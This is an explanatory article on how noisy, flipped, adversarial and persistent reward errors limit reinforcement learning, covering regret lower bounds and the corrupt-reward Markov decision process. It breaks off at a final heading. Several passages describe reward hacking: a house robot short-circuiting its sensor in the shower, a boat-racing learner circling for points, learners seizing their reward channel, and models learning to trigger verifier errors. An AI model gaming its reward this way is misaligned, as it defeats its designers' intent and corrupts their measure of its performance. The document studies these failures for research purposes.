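# How noisy and corrupted rewards limit reinforcement learning: the information-theoretic bounds

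## Rewards, regret and how limits on learning are proved

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, improves by trial and error. The learner takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. Engineers use the method to control robots, place advertisements and train language models. Nobody tells the learner which action was right, so the information in the rewards limits what it can learn about its task. Information theory, the mathematics of how much information a signal carries, can be used to quantify that limit.

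The true reward is the one the designer intends and uses to judge performance. The observed reward is the number the learner receives, and it differs from the true reward for ordinary reasons. A camera that inspects parts on a production line gets dirt on its lens and passes scratched parts. A programmer who rewards a model for code that passes a set of tests leaves some cases untested, so wrong programs get through. Human graders tire, misread answers or share a misconception. Some of these errors are random, while others bias the reward in the same direction every time. To measure how much harder any of these errors makes learning, one first needs to know how hard learning is when the reward has no fault, because chance alone already makes it difficult.

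### Bandits and Markov decision processes

The simplest setting is the multi-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) traces it to work on clinical trials in 1933, where a doctor had to decide which treatment to give the next patient. The learner has K actions, called arms. On each of T trials, it picks one arm and receives a random reward from a distribution that depends on the arm and that the learner doesn't know. It never sees the rewards the other arms would have given.

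Suppose a workshop machine has two settings, A and B. Each trial makes one part, and the reward is 1 for a sound part and 0 for a defective one. Setting A makes sound parts 50% of the time and B 60%. Someone who knew these rates would always use B. A learner that doesn't know them has to use some trials to find out which setting is better, and chance results can mislead it.

A Markov decision process adds a state, which the learner's actions can change. In the definition used by Osband and Van Roy (2016) in *On Lower Bounds for Regret in Reinforcement Learning*, the learner sees the current state and chooses an action, and the two together determine the probability of each reward and each next state. A bandit is the special case with a single state. Osband and Van Roy give a two-state example that fits the workshop, here with made-up numbers. The machine is either running, which gives a reward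 of 1 per step, or jammed, which gives 0. A jammed machine restarts with probability 0.2 per step whatever the setting. A running machine jams with probability 0.2 under A and 0.1 under B.

A policy is a rule, possibly random, for choosing an action in each state; "always B" is one. The value of a policy from a given state is the expected total reward from that state onward. That total may be infinite if the process never ends, so theorists either count only a fixed number of steps, take the average per step, or discount. Discounting multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1−γ), the effective horizon, which is roughly the number of future steps that matter. With γ = 0.9 it is ten steps. Starting from a running machine, "always A" has a value of about 6.1 and "always B" about 7.6, compared with 10 for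 a machine that never jams. The long-run averages per step are 0.5 and 0.67. A difference of 0.1 in the chance of a jam leads to a difference of 0.17 in average reward because a jam also reduces the reward in the steps that follow it.

Regret is the true reward lost compared with always acting optimally, summed over all trials. For a bandit it has a simple form. Write Δₐ for the gap between the average reward of the best arm and that of arm a, and Nₐ for the number of times the learner tries arm a. Then

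regret(T) = Σₐ Δₐ · E[Nₐ],

where E denotes the expected value. In the one-state workshop, a learner that tries A 200 times in 1,000 trials has a regret of 200 × 0.1 = 20 sound parts. The yardstick here is the arm that is best on average. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prefer it to the arm that happened to do best in hindsight, since luck alone can contribute an amount of order √T to the second comparison.

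### A limit on every algorithm

Many results in this field show that a particular algorithm does badly, and in the two examples here a different algorithm does better. Explore-first, a natural design, tries every arm a fixed number of times and then commits to the apparent winner. An exercise in Slivkins's *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) is to prove that with two arms, any algorithm of this kind has a worst-case regret of order T^(2/3) over T trials, which is 10,000 when T is a million. Algorithms that keep adjusting as results come in reduce this to order √T, or 1,000. UCB, another popular method, picks the arm with the highest optimistic estimate. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi point out that its regret grows in proportion to T on certain fixed sequences of rewards, while a randomised method called Exp3 avoids this.

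A lower bound on regret states that for any algorithm, there is a problem in a given class on which its regret is at least a certain amount. The bound cannot apply to every problem, because some algorithms do perfectly on some problems. Slivkins gives the example of an algorithm that always plays arm 1, which has zero regret whenever arm 1 is best.

*Explore First, Exploit Next* (Garivier, Ménard and Stoltz, 2016) distinguishes statements of this kind from bounds that hold on all problems, which need some condition to rule out silly algorithms. The classic example, due to Lai and Robbins, is that if an algorithm's regret grows more slowly than any power of T on every problem, then on each problem it must eventually lose at least a constant times ln T. For the workshop with its 50% and 60% settings, that comes to about 4.9 ln T, or 68 parts lost over a run of a million. This is far less than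 the worst case, but the worst case still matters, partly because a designer who does not know which problem the learner faces cannot promise better, and partly because the logarithmic phase can be slow to arrive. Garivier and colleagues prove that regret grows almost linearly at first, and remark that the final phase may be out of reach in applications, especially with many arms.

### Measuring how alike two worlds look

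Proofs of lower bounds turn on how hard it is to tell one problem from another by looking at data. The standard measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. For two probability distributions p and q over the same outcomes x,

KL(p, q) = Σₓ p(x) · ln( p(x) / q(x) ).

The logarithm measures how strongly a single outcome x favours p over q. The divergence is the average of that evidence when p is the true distribution. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. KL(p, q) and KL(q, p) generally differ, so the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense.

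The divergence of a 60% coin from a fair one is 0.6 ln 1.2 + 0.4 ln 0.8, or about 0.020. For a 51% coin it is about 0.0002. Making the gap ten times smaller makes each toss about a hundred times less informative, and this quadratic relationship produces the square roots in later bounds. Divergence adds up over independent observations, so a hundred tosses of the 60% coin have a total divergence of about 2.

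The other tool is the data-processing inequality. Luccioli (2025), in *Information theory in Lean*, a talk on putting the subject into the proof checker Lean, gives it in words: processing the data from two distributions cannot make them easier to distinguish. If f is any procedure, random or not, and f(p) is the distribution of its output when the input comes from p, then

KL( f(p), f(q) ) ≤ KL(p, q).

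Processing data can preserve the divergence between two possible sources but never increase it. Discarding half of a set of independent, identical tosses, for instance, halves the divergence. This inequality applies to a learning algorithm because the algorithm is a procedure that turns past rewards into a choice. It also applies to anything that alters the true reward before it reaches the learner. If a dirty camera errs by the same rule in two worlds, the rewards it reports make those worlds no easier to tell apart than the true rewards would.

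### The two-world argument

Suppose one setting of the workshop machine makes a sound part with probability ½ + Δ and the other with probability ½, and the learner does not know which is better. Setting A is better in World 1 and setting B in World 2. In either world, each use of the worse setting lowers the expected number of sound parts by Δ.

The next step is to bound how much the records of trials differ between the two worlds. Each trial is a toss of a fair coin in one world and of a slightly loaded coin in the other, and for small Δ the divergence between the two coins is at most 4Δ². These divergences add up across trials by the chain rule, even though the learner picks each setting based on earlier results. The full records of T trials therefore have a divergence of at most 4Δ²T.

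What the learner does on any trial is a function of the record so far, plus perhaps some random numbers of its own. By the data-processing inequality its behaviour can differ between the worlds no more than the records do. Pinsker's inequality turns this into probabilities. For any event E,

2 · (P₁(E) − P₂(E))² ≤ KL(P₁, P₂),

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities in the two worlds. Let E be the event that the learner picks A on some given trial. Its probability can then differ between the worlds by at most Δ√(2T). If Δ is set to 1/√(8T), that difference is at most ½.

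The mistake is picking B in World 1 and picking A in World 2. The probabilities of these mistakes add up to 1 − (P₁(E) − P₂(E)), which is at least ½. Each mistake adds Δ to the regret, so over T trials the regrets in the two worlds total at least ΔT/2. One of them must therefore be at least ΔT/4, which is about √T/11. The calculation assumes nothing about how the learner works, so the bound applies to every learner.

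The choice of Δ is a compromise, because a larger gap adds more regret per mistake but is also easier to detect. The worst problem for a given T has a gap of order 1/√T, which is just too small to detect in the time available.

Garivier and colleagues fold the middle steps into one inequality, valid for any strategy and any two bandit problems ν and ν′:

Σₐ E_ν[Nₐ] · KL(νₐ, ν′ₐ) ≥ kl( E_ν[Z], E_ν′[Z] ).

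The left-hand side is the information the learner gathers: the number of times it tries each arm multiplied by the information one trial of that arm gives. On the right, Z is any quantity between 0 and 1 that the learner's record determines, such as the share of trials it gives to one arm, and kl is the divergence between two coins whose chances of heads are the averages of Z in the two worlds. The left-hand side therefore limits how differently the learner can behave in the two worlds.

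Pinsker's inequality becomes useless when the divergence is large, because its limit on the difference between two probabilities then exceeds 1. *Information Theoretic Minimax Lower Bounds* derives a second bound that still works there. Any test for deciding between two worlds errs in one of them with probability at least ¼ · exp(−KL). To keep the error at or below 1% in both worlds, the divergence must reach ln 25, about 3.2. At that error rate, telling a 60% setting from a 50% one therefore takes at least 160 parts, and telling 51% from 50% takes about 16,000.

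The two worlds must look alike but have different best arms. If they shared a best arm, the learner could play it forever and lose nothing, without knowing which world it was in. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Bandits with Multiple Optimal Arms*, study what happens when many arms are best, as in writing code or solving mathematics problems, where many answers are right.

### The baseline: regret of order √(KT)

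With K arms, the learner has to spread its trials more thinly. Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi start their proof from a reference world in which all arms are equally good. Suppose each arm there gives a reward of 1 with probability ½. World j is the same except that arm j gives this reward with probability ½ + Δ. Only trials of arm j help distinguish World j from the reference world, where an arm gets T/K trials on average. The divergence available for identifying the better arm is therefore about 4Δ²T/K, smaller by a factor of K than before.

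Now average over all K worlds. The share of its trials that the learner gives to the good arm is at most

1/K + Δ√(2T/K).

The first term comes from blind guessing, and the second is the most that the data can add. Setting Δ = ¼√(K/(2T)) makes the second term ¼. With two or more arms, the learner then picks wrong arms in at least a quarter of its trials, averaged over the worlds. Its average regret is therefore at least ΔT/4, or about √(KT)/23, and its regret in at least one world must be at least as large as this average.

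The constant depends on how carefully the calculation is done. Osband and Van Roy get 1/24, while Garivier and colleagues get 1/20, with √(KT) replaced by T when there are fewer trials than arms. The order of growth matters more than the constant. For K = 10 arms and T = 1,000,000 trials, √(KT) is about 3,160, or about 0.003 of reward per trial. This gives only the scale of the regret. With the constant 1/20, the theorem guarantees a regret of at least 158 on some problem. Quadrupling the number of trials doubles the regret, so the loss per trial halves.

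This order of regret is attainable, and no better order is possible. The best known algorithms carried an extra logarithmic factor until Audibert and Bubeck removed it in *Minimax policies for adversarial and stochastic bandits* (2009). Upper bounds on regret can also be expressed in terms of information. *Information-Theoretic Confidence Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Lu and Van Roy, 2019) bounds the expected regret in a single period by a multiple of the square root of the information gained in that period, plus a small error term. Under a good algorithm, the learner therefore expects to learn a lot in any period with large expected regret.

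The baseline assumes that good arms are rare. For K arms of which A are equally best, Ji and colleagues show that the unavoidable regret is of order (K − A)/√(KA) · √T, up to logarithmic factors. With ten arms and a million trials, the formula gives roughly 2,800 when one arm is best, 700 when five are and 105 when nine are. An algorithm must be given a rough count of the good arms to benefit from there being many. If it is tuned for many good arms and there are few, its regret is markedly higher than necessary.

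Proofs for problems with several states are harder but follow the same plan. In Osband and Van Roy's two-state process, the learner knows the rewards but not the transitions, and one action is slightly less likely than the rest to leave the rewarding state. Estimating that probability is the same task as estimating the bias of a coin, so the comparison with an uninformed learner carries over. The details are still easy to get wrong. Osband and Van Roy found that Bartlett and Tewari's 2009 proof of a stronger bound does not hold by the standard techniques, and they suggest treating the result as a conjecture that is probably false.

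## Classifying the error in a reward signal

Even with a faultless reward, every learner has regret of order √(KT) on some problem. The extra regret from a faulty reward depends mainly on the pattern of its errors. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of verifiers, the programs or models that mark a language model's answers during training, and concluded that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate. Calculating the extra regret therefore starts with identifying the kind of error, and most of the theory concerns five kinds.

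### Five kinds of error

Zero-mean noise adds a random amount to each reward, and these amounts average out to zero for every action. The average observed reward of each action is therefore correct in the long run. A grader produces this kind of noise if their marks for each essay are sometimes too high and sometimes too low, but would average out to the correct mark if they graded it many times.

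Random flips turn a pass into a fail, or a fail into a pass, at fixed rates. In Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, the defining condition is independence: given the true reward, the chance of an error does not depend on the question or the answer. Suppose a loose cable makes the workshop camera pass 10% of defective parts and reject 20% of sound ones, whichever setting made them. Gupta and Joshi give the general formula for a true reward of 0 or 1:

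average observed reward = FPR + J · average true reward,

where FPR is the false positive rate, FNR the false negative rate, and J = 1 − FPR − FNR is Youden's index. Here J is 0.7, so settings that make 50% and 60% sound parts appear to make 45% and 52%. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.07, but B stays ahead, as it would for any J above zero.

A third kind of error replaces a random fraction η of the rewards with arbitrary values. *CRIMED* (Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023) gives as examples fake users who skew product rankings and outliers in financial data. Suppose customers like product A 50% of the time and product B 60%, and fake accounts submit one rating in eleven, always praising A and panning B. Both products then have an approval rate of 54.5%. The ratings would look the same if A were the 60% product and the fake accounts favoured B. No number of ratings can distinguish the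 two cases, so in one of them the learner picks the worse product at least half the time, however long it runs. *CRIMED* also allows false values of any size. A single one can shift an average by any amount, so the paper estimates rewards with the median.

An adversary with a budget can change rewards however it likes, as long as the changes stay within a fixed total. In *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (2018), the adversary knows the learner's past choices and all the true rewards so far. One example is a rival firm that can buy at most 500 fake clicks on an advertisement. A bound that holds against the worst possible changes also covers accidents of the same total size, such as the errors from a camera whose lens is dirty for an afternoon.

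The fifth kind is a persistent error tied to particular states or actions. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that found that one math answer checker accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or larger. The checker makes the same mistake every time, so averaging over repeated attempts does not remove the error. Egashira and colleagues call such errors systematic and point out that the false positive and false negative rates can change during training, because the model may learn to trigger the errors or avoid them.

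An error can be random in origin and still be persistent for the learner. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) separates faulty checkers from wrong reference answers, and one of its noise models uses a random integer between 1 and 1,000 as the reference answer to a problem. That number is drawn only once, so the same wrong answer earns the reward on every attempt. Telling random flips from persistent errors requires checking whether mistakes recur when the learner retries the same question. Real verifiers can fall between the two. Gupta and Joshi report a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight attempts at the same question, though part of this may only reflect how hard the question was.

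### Three measures of the total change

Write cₜ(a) for the change made to the reward of action a on trial t, and aₜ for the action the learner took. Liu, Tajdini and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*, compare several ways of adding up these changes, of which three matter most here:

- the corruption budget, C = Σₜ |cₜ(aₜ)|, which counts only changes to the actions taken;
- the worst-action corruption budget, C∞ = Σₜ maxₐ |cₜ(a)|, which counts the largest change on each trial, whether or not the learner took that action;
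- the uniform measure, T · maxₜ,ₐ |cₜ(a)|, which charges every trial for the largest change that occurs anywhere.

The change to the reward for the action taken cannot exceed the largest change on that trial, which cannot exceed the largest change on any trial. Hence C ≤ C∞ ≤ the uniform measure.

Suppose the workshop camera now gives each part a quality score between 0 and 1. The table shows the score each setting would have received on five trials, before and after corruption.

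| Trial | A: true → observed | B: true → observed | Setting used | Change to the score received | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.7 → 0.7 | B | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 → 0.8 | 0.6 → 0.6 | B | 0 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.6 → 0.8 | 0.7 → 0.6 | B | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 → 0.5 | 0.6 → 0.3 | A | 0 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 0.5 → 0.7 | 0.5 → 0.5 | A | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Adding up the last two columns gives C = 0.3 and C∞ = 1.1. The largest single change is 0.4, so the uniform measure is 5 × 0.4 = 2.0. With the same changes, C would have been 0.8 for a learner that always used A and 0.4 for one that always used B. So for a fixed set of changes, only C depends on the learner's choices.

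The uniform measure suits an error that is about equally large on every trial, but it exaggerates rare errors. If an error of size 1 occurs on only one of a thousand trials, C∞ is 1 and the uniform measure is 1,000. For this reason, Liu and colleagues call guarantees based on the uniform measure rather pessimistic in an appendix to *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits*.

In *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Du and Jamieson extend C∞ to problems with states by taking the largest change in reward over all states and actions at each step. A false score for the running state of a machine therefore counts even while the machine is jammed. They total changes to the transition probabilities separately.

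The classification is needed alongside these totals because errors with the same total can have different effects. If a faulty camera flips 10% of its verdicts at random, C is about 100 after 1,000 trials and keeps growing, but J is 0.8 and the better setting still looks better. An adversary with a C of 100 could concentrate its changes on the better setting and make it look worse than the other.

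### Strong and weak adversaries

A strong adversary chooses how to change the reward after seeing the learner's action, while a weak adversary must choose beforehand. For example, a bot that sees which advertisement a site has displayed and then decides whether to click is a strong adversary. Someone who posts fake reviews before a recommender picks a product is a weak one.

*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo et al., 2024) shows the difference with a simple attack that makes the best arm look worse than the runner-up. A strong adversary has to alter the reward only on trials in which the learner uses the best arm. The learner soon gives that arm up, so the total change to the rewards can be as low as order log T, depending on the algorithm. A weak adversary does not know when the learner will use the best arm, so it has to lower that arm's reward on all T trials.

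Learners often choose arms at random to protect themselves, but a strong adversary can exploit this. Algorithms such as Exp3 divide each reward by the probability of having chosen that arm, to compensate for the rounds in which they did not choose it. Di and Gu (2026), in *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions*, explain that a strong adversary can wait until the learner draws a rare arm before corrupting the reward. If the arm had a probability of 1%, a change of 0.5 in the reward shifts the estimate by 50. A weak adversary that commits to the same change before the draw has a 99% chance of affecting nothing, so the expected shift is only 0.5.

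Names and notation vary between papers. Wang and colleagues call the weak adversary "medium". Ito (2021), in *On Optimal Robustness to Adversarial Corruption in Online Decision Problems*, calls weak corruption "oblivious" and strong corruption "targeted". Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, write C for what Liu and colleagues call C∞. Anyone who substitutes a number for C in a published bound has to check which total C stands for in that paper.

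### Timing and measure as two views of one thing

Liu and colleagues show that the adversary's timing and the measure of corruption are two ways to describe the same difference. In the first, the adversary chooses one amount of corruption per trial, either after seeing the action (strong) or before (weak), and the total corruption is the sum of these amounts. In the second, the adversary always moves first and chooses a change for every action. The total then sums either the change for the action taken in each trial, which gives C and corresponds to the strong adversary, or the largest change for any action, which gives C∞ and corresponds to the weak one.

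These agree because a strong adversary's rule depends only on what has happened so far, so the adversary could write it down before the learner moves. For example, an adversary that will subtract 0.3 if the learner uses B and do nothing if it uses A could write "A: 0, B: −0.3". Once the learner has chosen, the adversary applies the matching entry, and C counts only that entry. Conversely, an adversary with such a list can wait for the action and then look up the entry. A weak adversary must fix a limit that holds whatever the learner does, so the limit has to cover the largest change on the list. The sum of these largest changes over all rounds is C∞.

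A guarantee in terms of C therefore holds against strong adversaries, and one in terms of C∞ holds against weak ones. The two are equivalent for a learner that never randomises, because the adversary can predict the learner's next action and corrupt only that action's reward, which makes C∞ equal to C.

### Regret on the true and the observed reward

Corruption also makes the word "regret" ambiguous. In the table of five trials, always using A would have earned a true total of 2.5, and always using B would have earned 3.1. The observed totals are 3.3 and 2.7. A learner that always used A would therefore have a regret of 0.6 on the true reward and none on the observed reward, and these figures are reversed for a learner that always used B.

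According to Ito, regret should use the changed values if the changes alter what the learner gains or loses, and the true values if they alter only what it sees. Ito also notes that the two regrets differ by at most 2C∞, which is 2.2 in the table. The choice therefore matters little unless corruption is heavy.

Gupta and colleagues describe an extreme case. One arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0, but on each trial the adversary swaps the two rewards with probability ½. Both arms then appear to give 0 or 1 with equal probability. Exp3 keeps its observed regret to order √T, as it does under any amount of corruption, but it cannot tell the arms apart. Over 1,000 trials it should choose the zero-reward arm about 500 times, for a true regret of about 500. The observed regret stays small because apparent gains on the swapped trials cancel real losses on the others.

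When click fraud or fake reviews corrupt the rewards, the designer cares about real customers, so Gupta and colleagues argue that regret on the corrupted rewards is the wrong measure. Di and Gu, Wang and colleagues, and Agrawal and colleagues all state their bounds for the uncorrupted rewards. Egashira and colleagues make the same distinction in training language models, tracking both the verifier's reward, which training maximises, and the reward from a perfect checker. The second reward is available only on tasks with a perfect checker, such as the sums of decimal numbers in their main experiments.

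### What each kind of error does to a bound

An error can affect a guarantee on true regret in four ways. It may only increase the number of trials the learner needs. It may add a total loss that does not grow with T, so the loss per trial still shrinks towards zero. It may cause a permanent loss on every trial, or it may leave no useful guarantee. In a bandit, if no arm's average reward is off by more than ε, the permanent loss is at most 2ε per trial, because the arm that looks best is at most 2ε worse than the best arm. The loss can be much larger in problems with states and errors of any size. Gupta and Joshi cite earlier theory in which a few corrupted states can bring regret close to the worst possible.

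| Kind of error | Form of the bound | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-mean noise | More trials | The noise has a limited spread |
| Random flips at fixed rates | More trials | J is above 0; at J = 0 the rewards carry no information, and below 0 the worst arm looks best |
| Random fraction η of arbitrary values | Permanent loss per trial, of order η at worst for rewards between 0 and 1 | Applies when gaps between arms are small compared with η; larger gaps cost only more trials |
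| Adversary with a total budget | Additive loss that grows with C (strong adversary) or C∞ (weak adversary) | The budget is small compared with T; otherwise no guarantee |
| Persistent error of at most ε | Permanent loss per trial, up to 2ε in a bandit | The limit ε holds for every action |
| Persistent error of any size in some states or actions | No guarantee | Further knowledge about the errors can restore one |

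## Checking whether the true reward can be learned at all

In the workshop, the records a learner collects in the two worlds grow more different with every trial, so enough trials reveal the better setting. Some reward errors, like the fake ratings in the previous section, remove that difference altogether, and the learner's regret then grows in proportion to T in at least one of the worlds. A designer therefore has to check whether the learner could find the right choice with any amount of data before calculating how much harm a faulty reward does.

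### The corrupt reward Markov decision process

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proposed a model for this question. A corrupt reward Markov decision process is an ordinary one with a finite number of states, plus a rule for each state that turns the true reward into the observed one. If the true reward in state s is R(s), a number between 0 and 1, the learner observes

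R̂(s) = hₛ( R(s) ),

where hₛ is the corruption function for that state. In a sound state hₛ returns the true reward unchanged. The learner sees the states and the observed rewards but never the true rewards, and regret counts only the true ones.

One of the paper's examples is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. In the shower, the corruption function turns every true reward into 1. Another example comes from a real experiment in 2016, when Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained a learner on a boat-racing game. It scored highly by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race. The observed reward in the lagoon was high, but the true reward, which depends on winning, was close to zero. The model also covers a learner that takes control of its own reward channel, since the states where it has control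 are just states with a very high observed reward.

The corruption function stays the same throughout, so the model describes persistent errors. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens if the corruption changes over time or responds to the learner's actions.

The learner is given a class of possible worlds, each with its own true rewards and corruption functions, but is not told which world it is in. Its worst-case regret is its highest regret across the worlds in the class. The results below differ mainly in how large this class can be.

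### The no-free-lunch theorem

If the class contains every reward function and every corruption function, with rewards evenly spaced from 0 to 1, then any policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst policy. This holds for any starting state and any number of steps. Everitt and colleagues call this a no-free-lunch theorem, after similar results about optimisation.

The proof pairs each world with a twin whose true rewards are reversed and whose corruption hides the reversal.

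1. Take any world, with true rewards R(s) and corruption functions hₛ. In its twin, the true reward of each state is 1 − R(s), and the corruption function first reverses its input and then applies the old rule, so that it turns x into hₛ(1 − x). The class contains the twin because it contains every function.
2. In the twin, the learner observes hₛ(1 − (1 − R(s))), which equals hₛ(R(s)). This is exactly what it observes in the first world, so it behaves in the same way in both and visits the same states equally often.
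3. The true rewards of a state in the two worlds add up to 1. If the learner expects to earn a true total of G over T steps in the first world, it therefore earns T − G in the twin.
4. Let M be the highest total that any policy can earn in the first world and m the lowest. The policy that does worst in the first world does best in the twin, where it earns T − m.
5. The learner's regret is M − G in the first world and (T − m) − (T − G) = G − m in the twin. The two add up to M − m, so at least one of them is (M − m)/2 or more.

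The difference M − m is also the regret of the worst policy in the first world. The theorem follows from choosing the world where this difference is largest.

The smallest case has two states. Suppose the house robot can move freely between the shower, where it observes a reward of 1, and the kitchen, where it bakes cakes and observes a reward of 0.

| | Shower | Kitchen | Corruption |
|---|---|---|---|
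| Observed reward in both worlds | 1 | 0 | |
| True reward in World 1 | 1 | 0 | None |
| True reward in World 2 | 0 | 1 | Reverses both rewards |

If the robot spends a share p of its time in the shower, it loses 1 − p per step in World 1 and p per step in World 2. A robot that trusts its sensor stays in the shower (p = 1), so it loses nothing in World 1 and 1 per step in World 2. One that avoids the shower because the reading looks suspicious (p = 0) loses 1 per step in World 1 and nothing in World 2. The smallest loss the robot can guarantee across both worlds is ½ per step, which it achieves by splitting its time equally. More steps would not help, because each one would look the same in both worlds.

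The factor of one half comes from comparing only two worlds. If there are n states and the learner can move freely between them, we can compare n worlds instead. Each state's observed reward is the same in every world, but in World j only state j has a true reward of 1, and all the others have 0. The fractions of time the learner spends in the n states add up to 1, so its true reward averages at most 1/n per step across the worlds. In at least one world, it therefore loses at least 1 − 1/n per step. A learner that ignores its rewards and chooses states at random never loses more than that. This agrees with what Everitt and colleagues conclude from their theorem, that no agent can outperform a random one without an assumption about the corruption.

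### Does the theorem prove too much?

The theorem allows any corruption, which is unrealistic because real sensors don't reverse every reward in a building. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the result is unsurprising, since a learner can't infer the true reward from an observed reward that may be unrelated to it. They think the result is useful because it forces researchers to state precisely how the two rewards are related. The proof shows that such a statement must exclude at least one world from every damaging pair.

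The same dispute arose over a related theorem about inferring people's values from their behaviour. In the online discussion *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, one participant points out that no algorithm can optimise an arbitrary environment either, yet people are still intelligent. The participant proposes assuming that human values are simple and that people are fairly good at acting on them. Another replies that these assumptions lead to wrong conclusions, because the simplest account of human values, for instance, is that people have no preferences. An assumption can therefore make a problem solvable in theory and still give the wrong answer if it isn't true of the case at hand.

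Everitt and colleagues rejected the assumption that the true and observed rewards never differ by more than some small ε, because all of their examples violate it. In the shower and lagoon examples, the observed reward is high and the true reward is near zero. If the assumption held in a bandit, it would limit the loss to 2ε per trial, as the previous section showed.

### Few corrupt states and a suspicious learner

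They chose to limit how many states can be corrupt, and then made the task easier in other ways too. Their assumptions are:

- Some states may be safe, meaning that the learner knows their rewards to be correct. The other n states are risky, and at most q of these are corrupt.
- The learner can get from any state to any other, and can stay in any state for as long as it likes.
- High rewards are common. For any level δ between 0 and 1, at most a share δ of the risky states have a true reward below δ. At least half of them, for example, have a true reward of ½ or more.

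The paper tests two idealised Bayesian learners under these assumptions. Both start with a probability for every world in the class and update these probabilities as observations arrive. The first maximises expected observed reward, while the second maximises expected true reward and uses observed reward only as evidence. The second learner allows for corruption and avoids a state if, by its estimates, the high reading there is probably false.

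Everitt and colleagues prove that even the second learner can do badly. Whenever q is at least 2, some class of worlds satisfies all the assumptions but gives both learners a worst-case regret of 1 − 1/n per step in the long run. With 100 risky states, two of them corrupt, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

The proof can be followed with five risky states, A to E, whose observed rewards are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The learner can move to any of them in one step. Once it has visited them all it has nothing more to find out, so it settles in the state it likes best. For the first learner this is E. In the twin world, the rewards of A and E have changed places:

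| State | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed reward in both worlds | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| True reward, no corruption | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| True reward, A and E corrupt | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

In the twin world, the learner stays in E and earns 0.2 per step but could have earned 1.0 in A. Its loss is 0.8, or 1 − 1/5.

Now suppose the second learner distrusts the reading of 1.0 and settles in D. This choice also has a twin, in which D has a true reward of 0.2 and A has a true reward of 1.0, so the loss is again 0.8. In general, the proof gives the learner's preferred state the lowest true reward and raises the true reward of the state with the lowest reading to 1. If the learner prefers the state with the lowest reading, no corruption is needed, because the learner has chosen badly even with correct readings.

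The safe states don't help the learner, because the proof gives all of them the lowest reward. The learner can stay put, so it may remain in the wrong state forever. The limit on corruption holds because each twin has only two corrupt states, and high rewards remain common because the proof adds a high reward to replace the one it removes. This replacement is also why q must be at least 2. In the example, lowering E alone would leave two of the five states with a reward of 0.2, and the third assumption permits only one.

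There must also be at least one world in which the second learner, after seeing every state, expects more true reward from one state than from any other. Almost all initial beliefs satisfy this condition, although some highly uniform ones do not.

Unlike the no-free-lunch theorem, which applies to all learners, this result applies only to these two. A quantilising learner, which chooses at random among the many states with high readings, is likely to miss the few corrupt ones. The 1 − 1/n figure is also a worst case. The second learner's average loss is small if it correctly assigns the twin world a very low probability.

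The worst case is still worth taking seriously, because a learner that searches for high readings will find the states where a fault produces them. Faults scattered at random over the states would rarely fall on the one the learner prefers, but in the shower and lagoon examples they did. In a small simulated grid with one corrupt tile, a standard learner averaged an observed reward of 0.92 but a true reward of about 0.01.

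The second learner fails because it lacks evidence, and more careful reasoning wouldn't help. It observes a state's reward only while in that state, so nothing it sees elsewhere can contradict a false reading. Everitt and colleagues show that decoupled feedback, which lets the learner get information about a state's reward from other states, can solve this problem.

### Spiky corruption

Another way to detect a false reading is to compare it with the readings of similar states. Mancuso and colleagues take this approach in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes* (2019). They start from the model of Everitt and colleagues and look for different assumptions that make the true task learnable. They suggest that corruption may be "spiky" under some measure of distance between states, meaning that a corrupt state stands out from its neighbours, and give an algorithm for detecting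 such states.

A made-up example shows why this helps. Five states lie in a row, and the designer knows that the true reward changes by at most 0.1 from one state to the next. The observed rewards are 0.3, 0.4, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.4. The third reading is incompatible with each of the other four, which are all compatible with one another. If corrupt states conflict with more of the readings than sound ones do, the third state must be the corrupt one. Its true reward must be within 0.1 of both neighbours' rewards, 0.4 and 0.5, so it lies between them. The fourth state is therefore at least as good as any other, and the learner can stay in it without ever having seen the third state's true reward.

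Smoothness of the true rewards is not enough without the assumption about the corruption. If R(s) changes slowly from state to state, so does 1 − R(s), and the reversed twin in the no-free-lunch proof is just as smooth as the original. The assumption about the corruption excludes the twin, because nearly all the twin's states are corrupt and none of them stands out from its neighbours. The method also cannot detect a fault that inflates the rewards of a whole region by gradually increasing amounts, since no state stands out there either. A designer relying on the method needs a measure of distance under which nearby states have similar true rewards, and a reason to think that faults are isolated.

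### A test for a given reward signal

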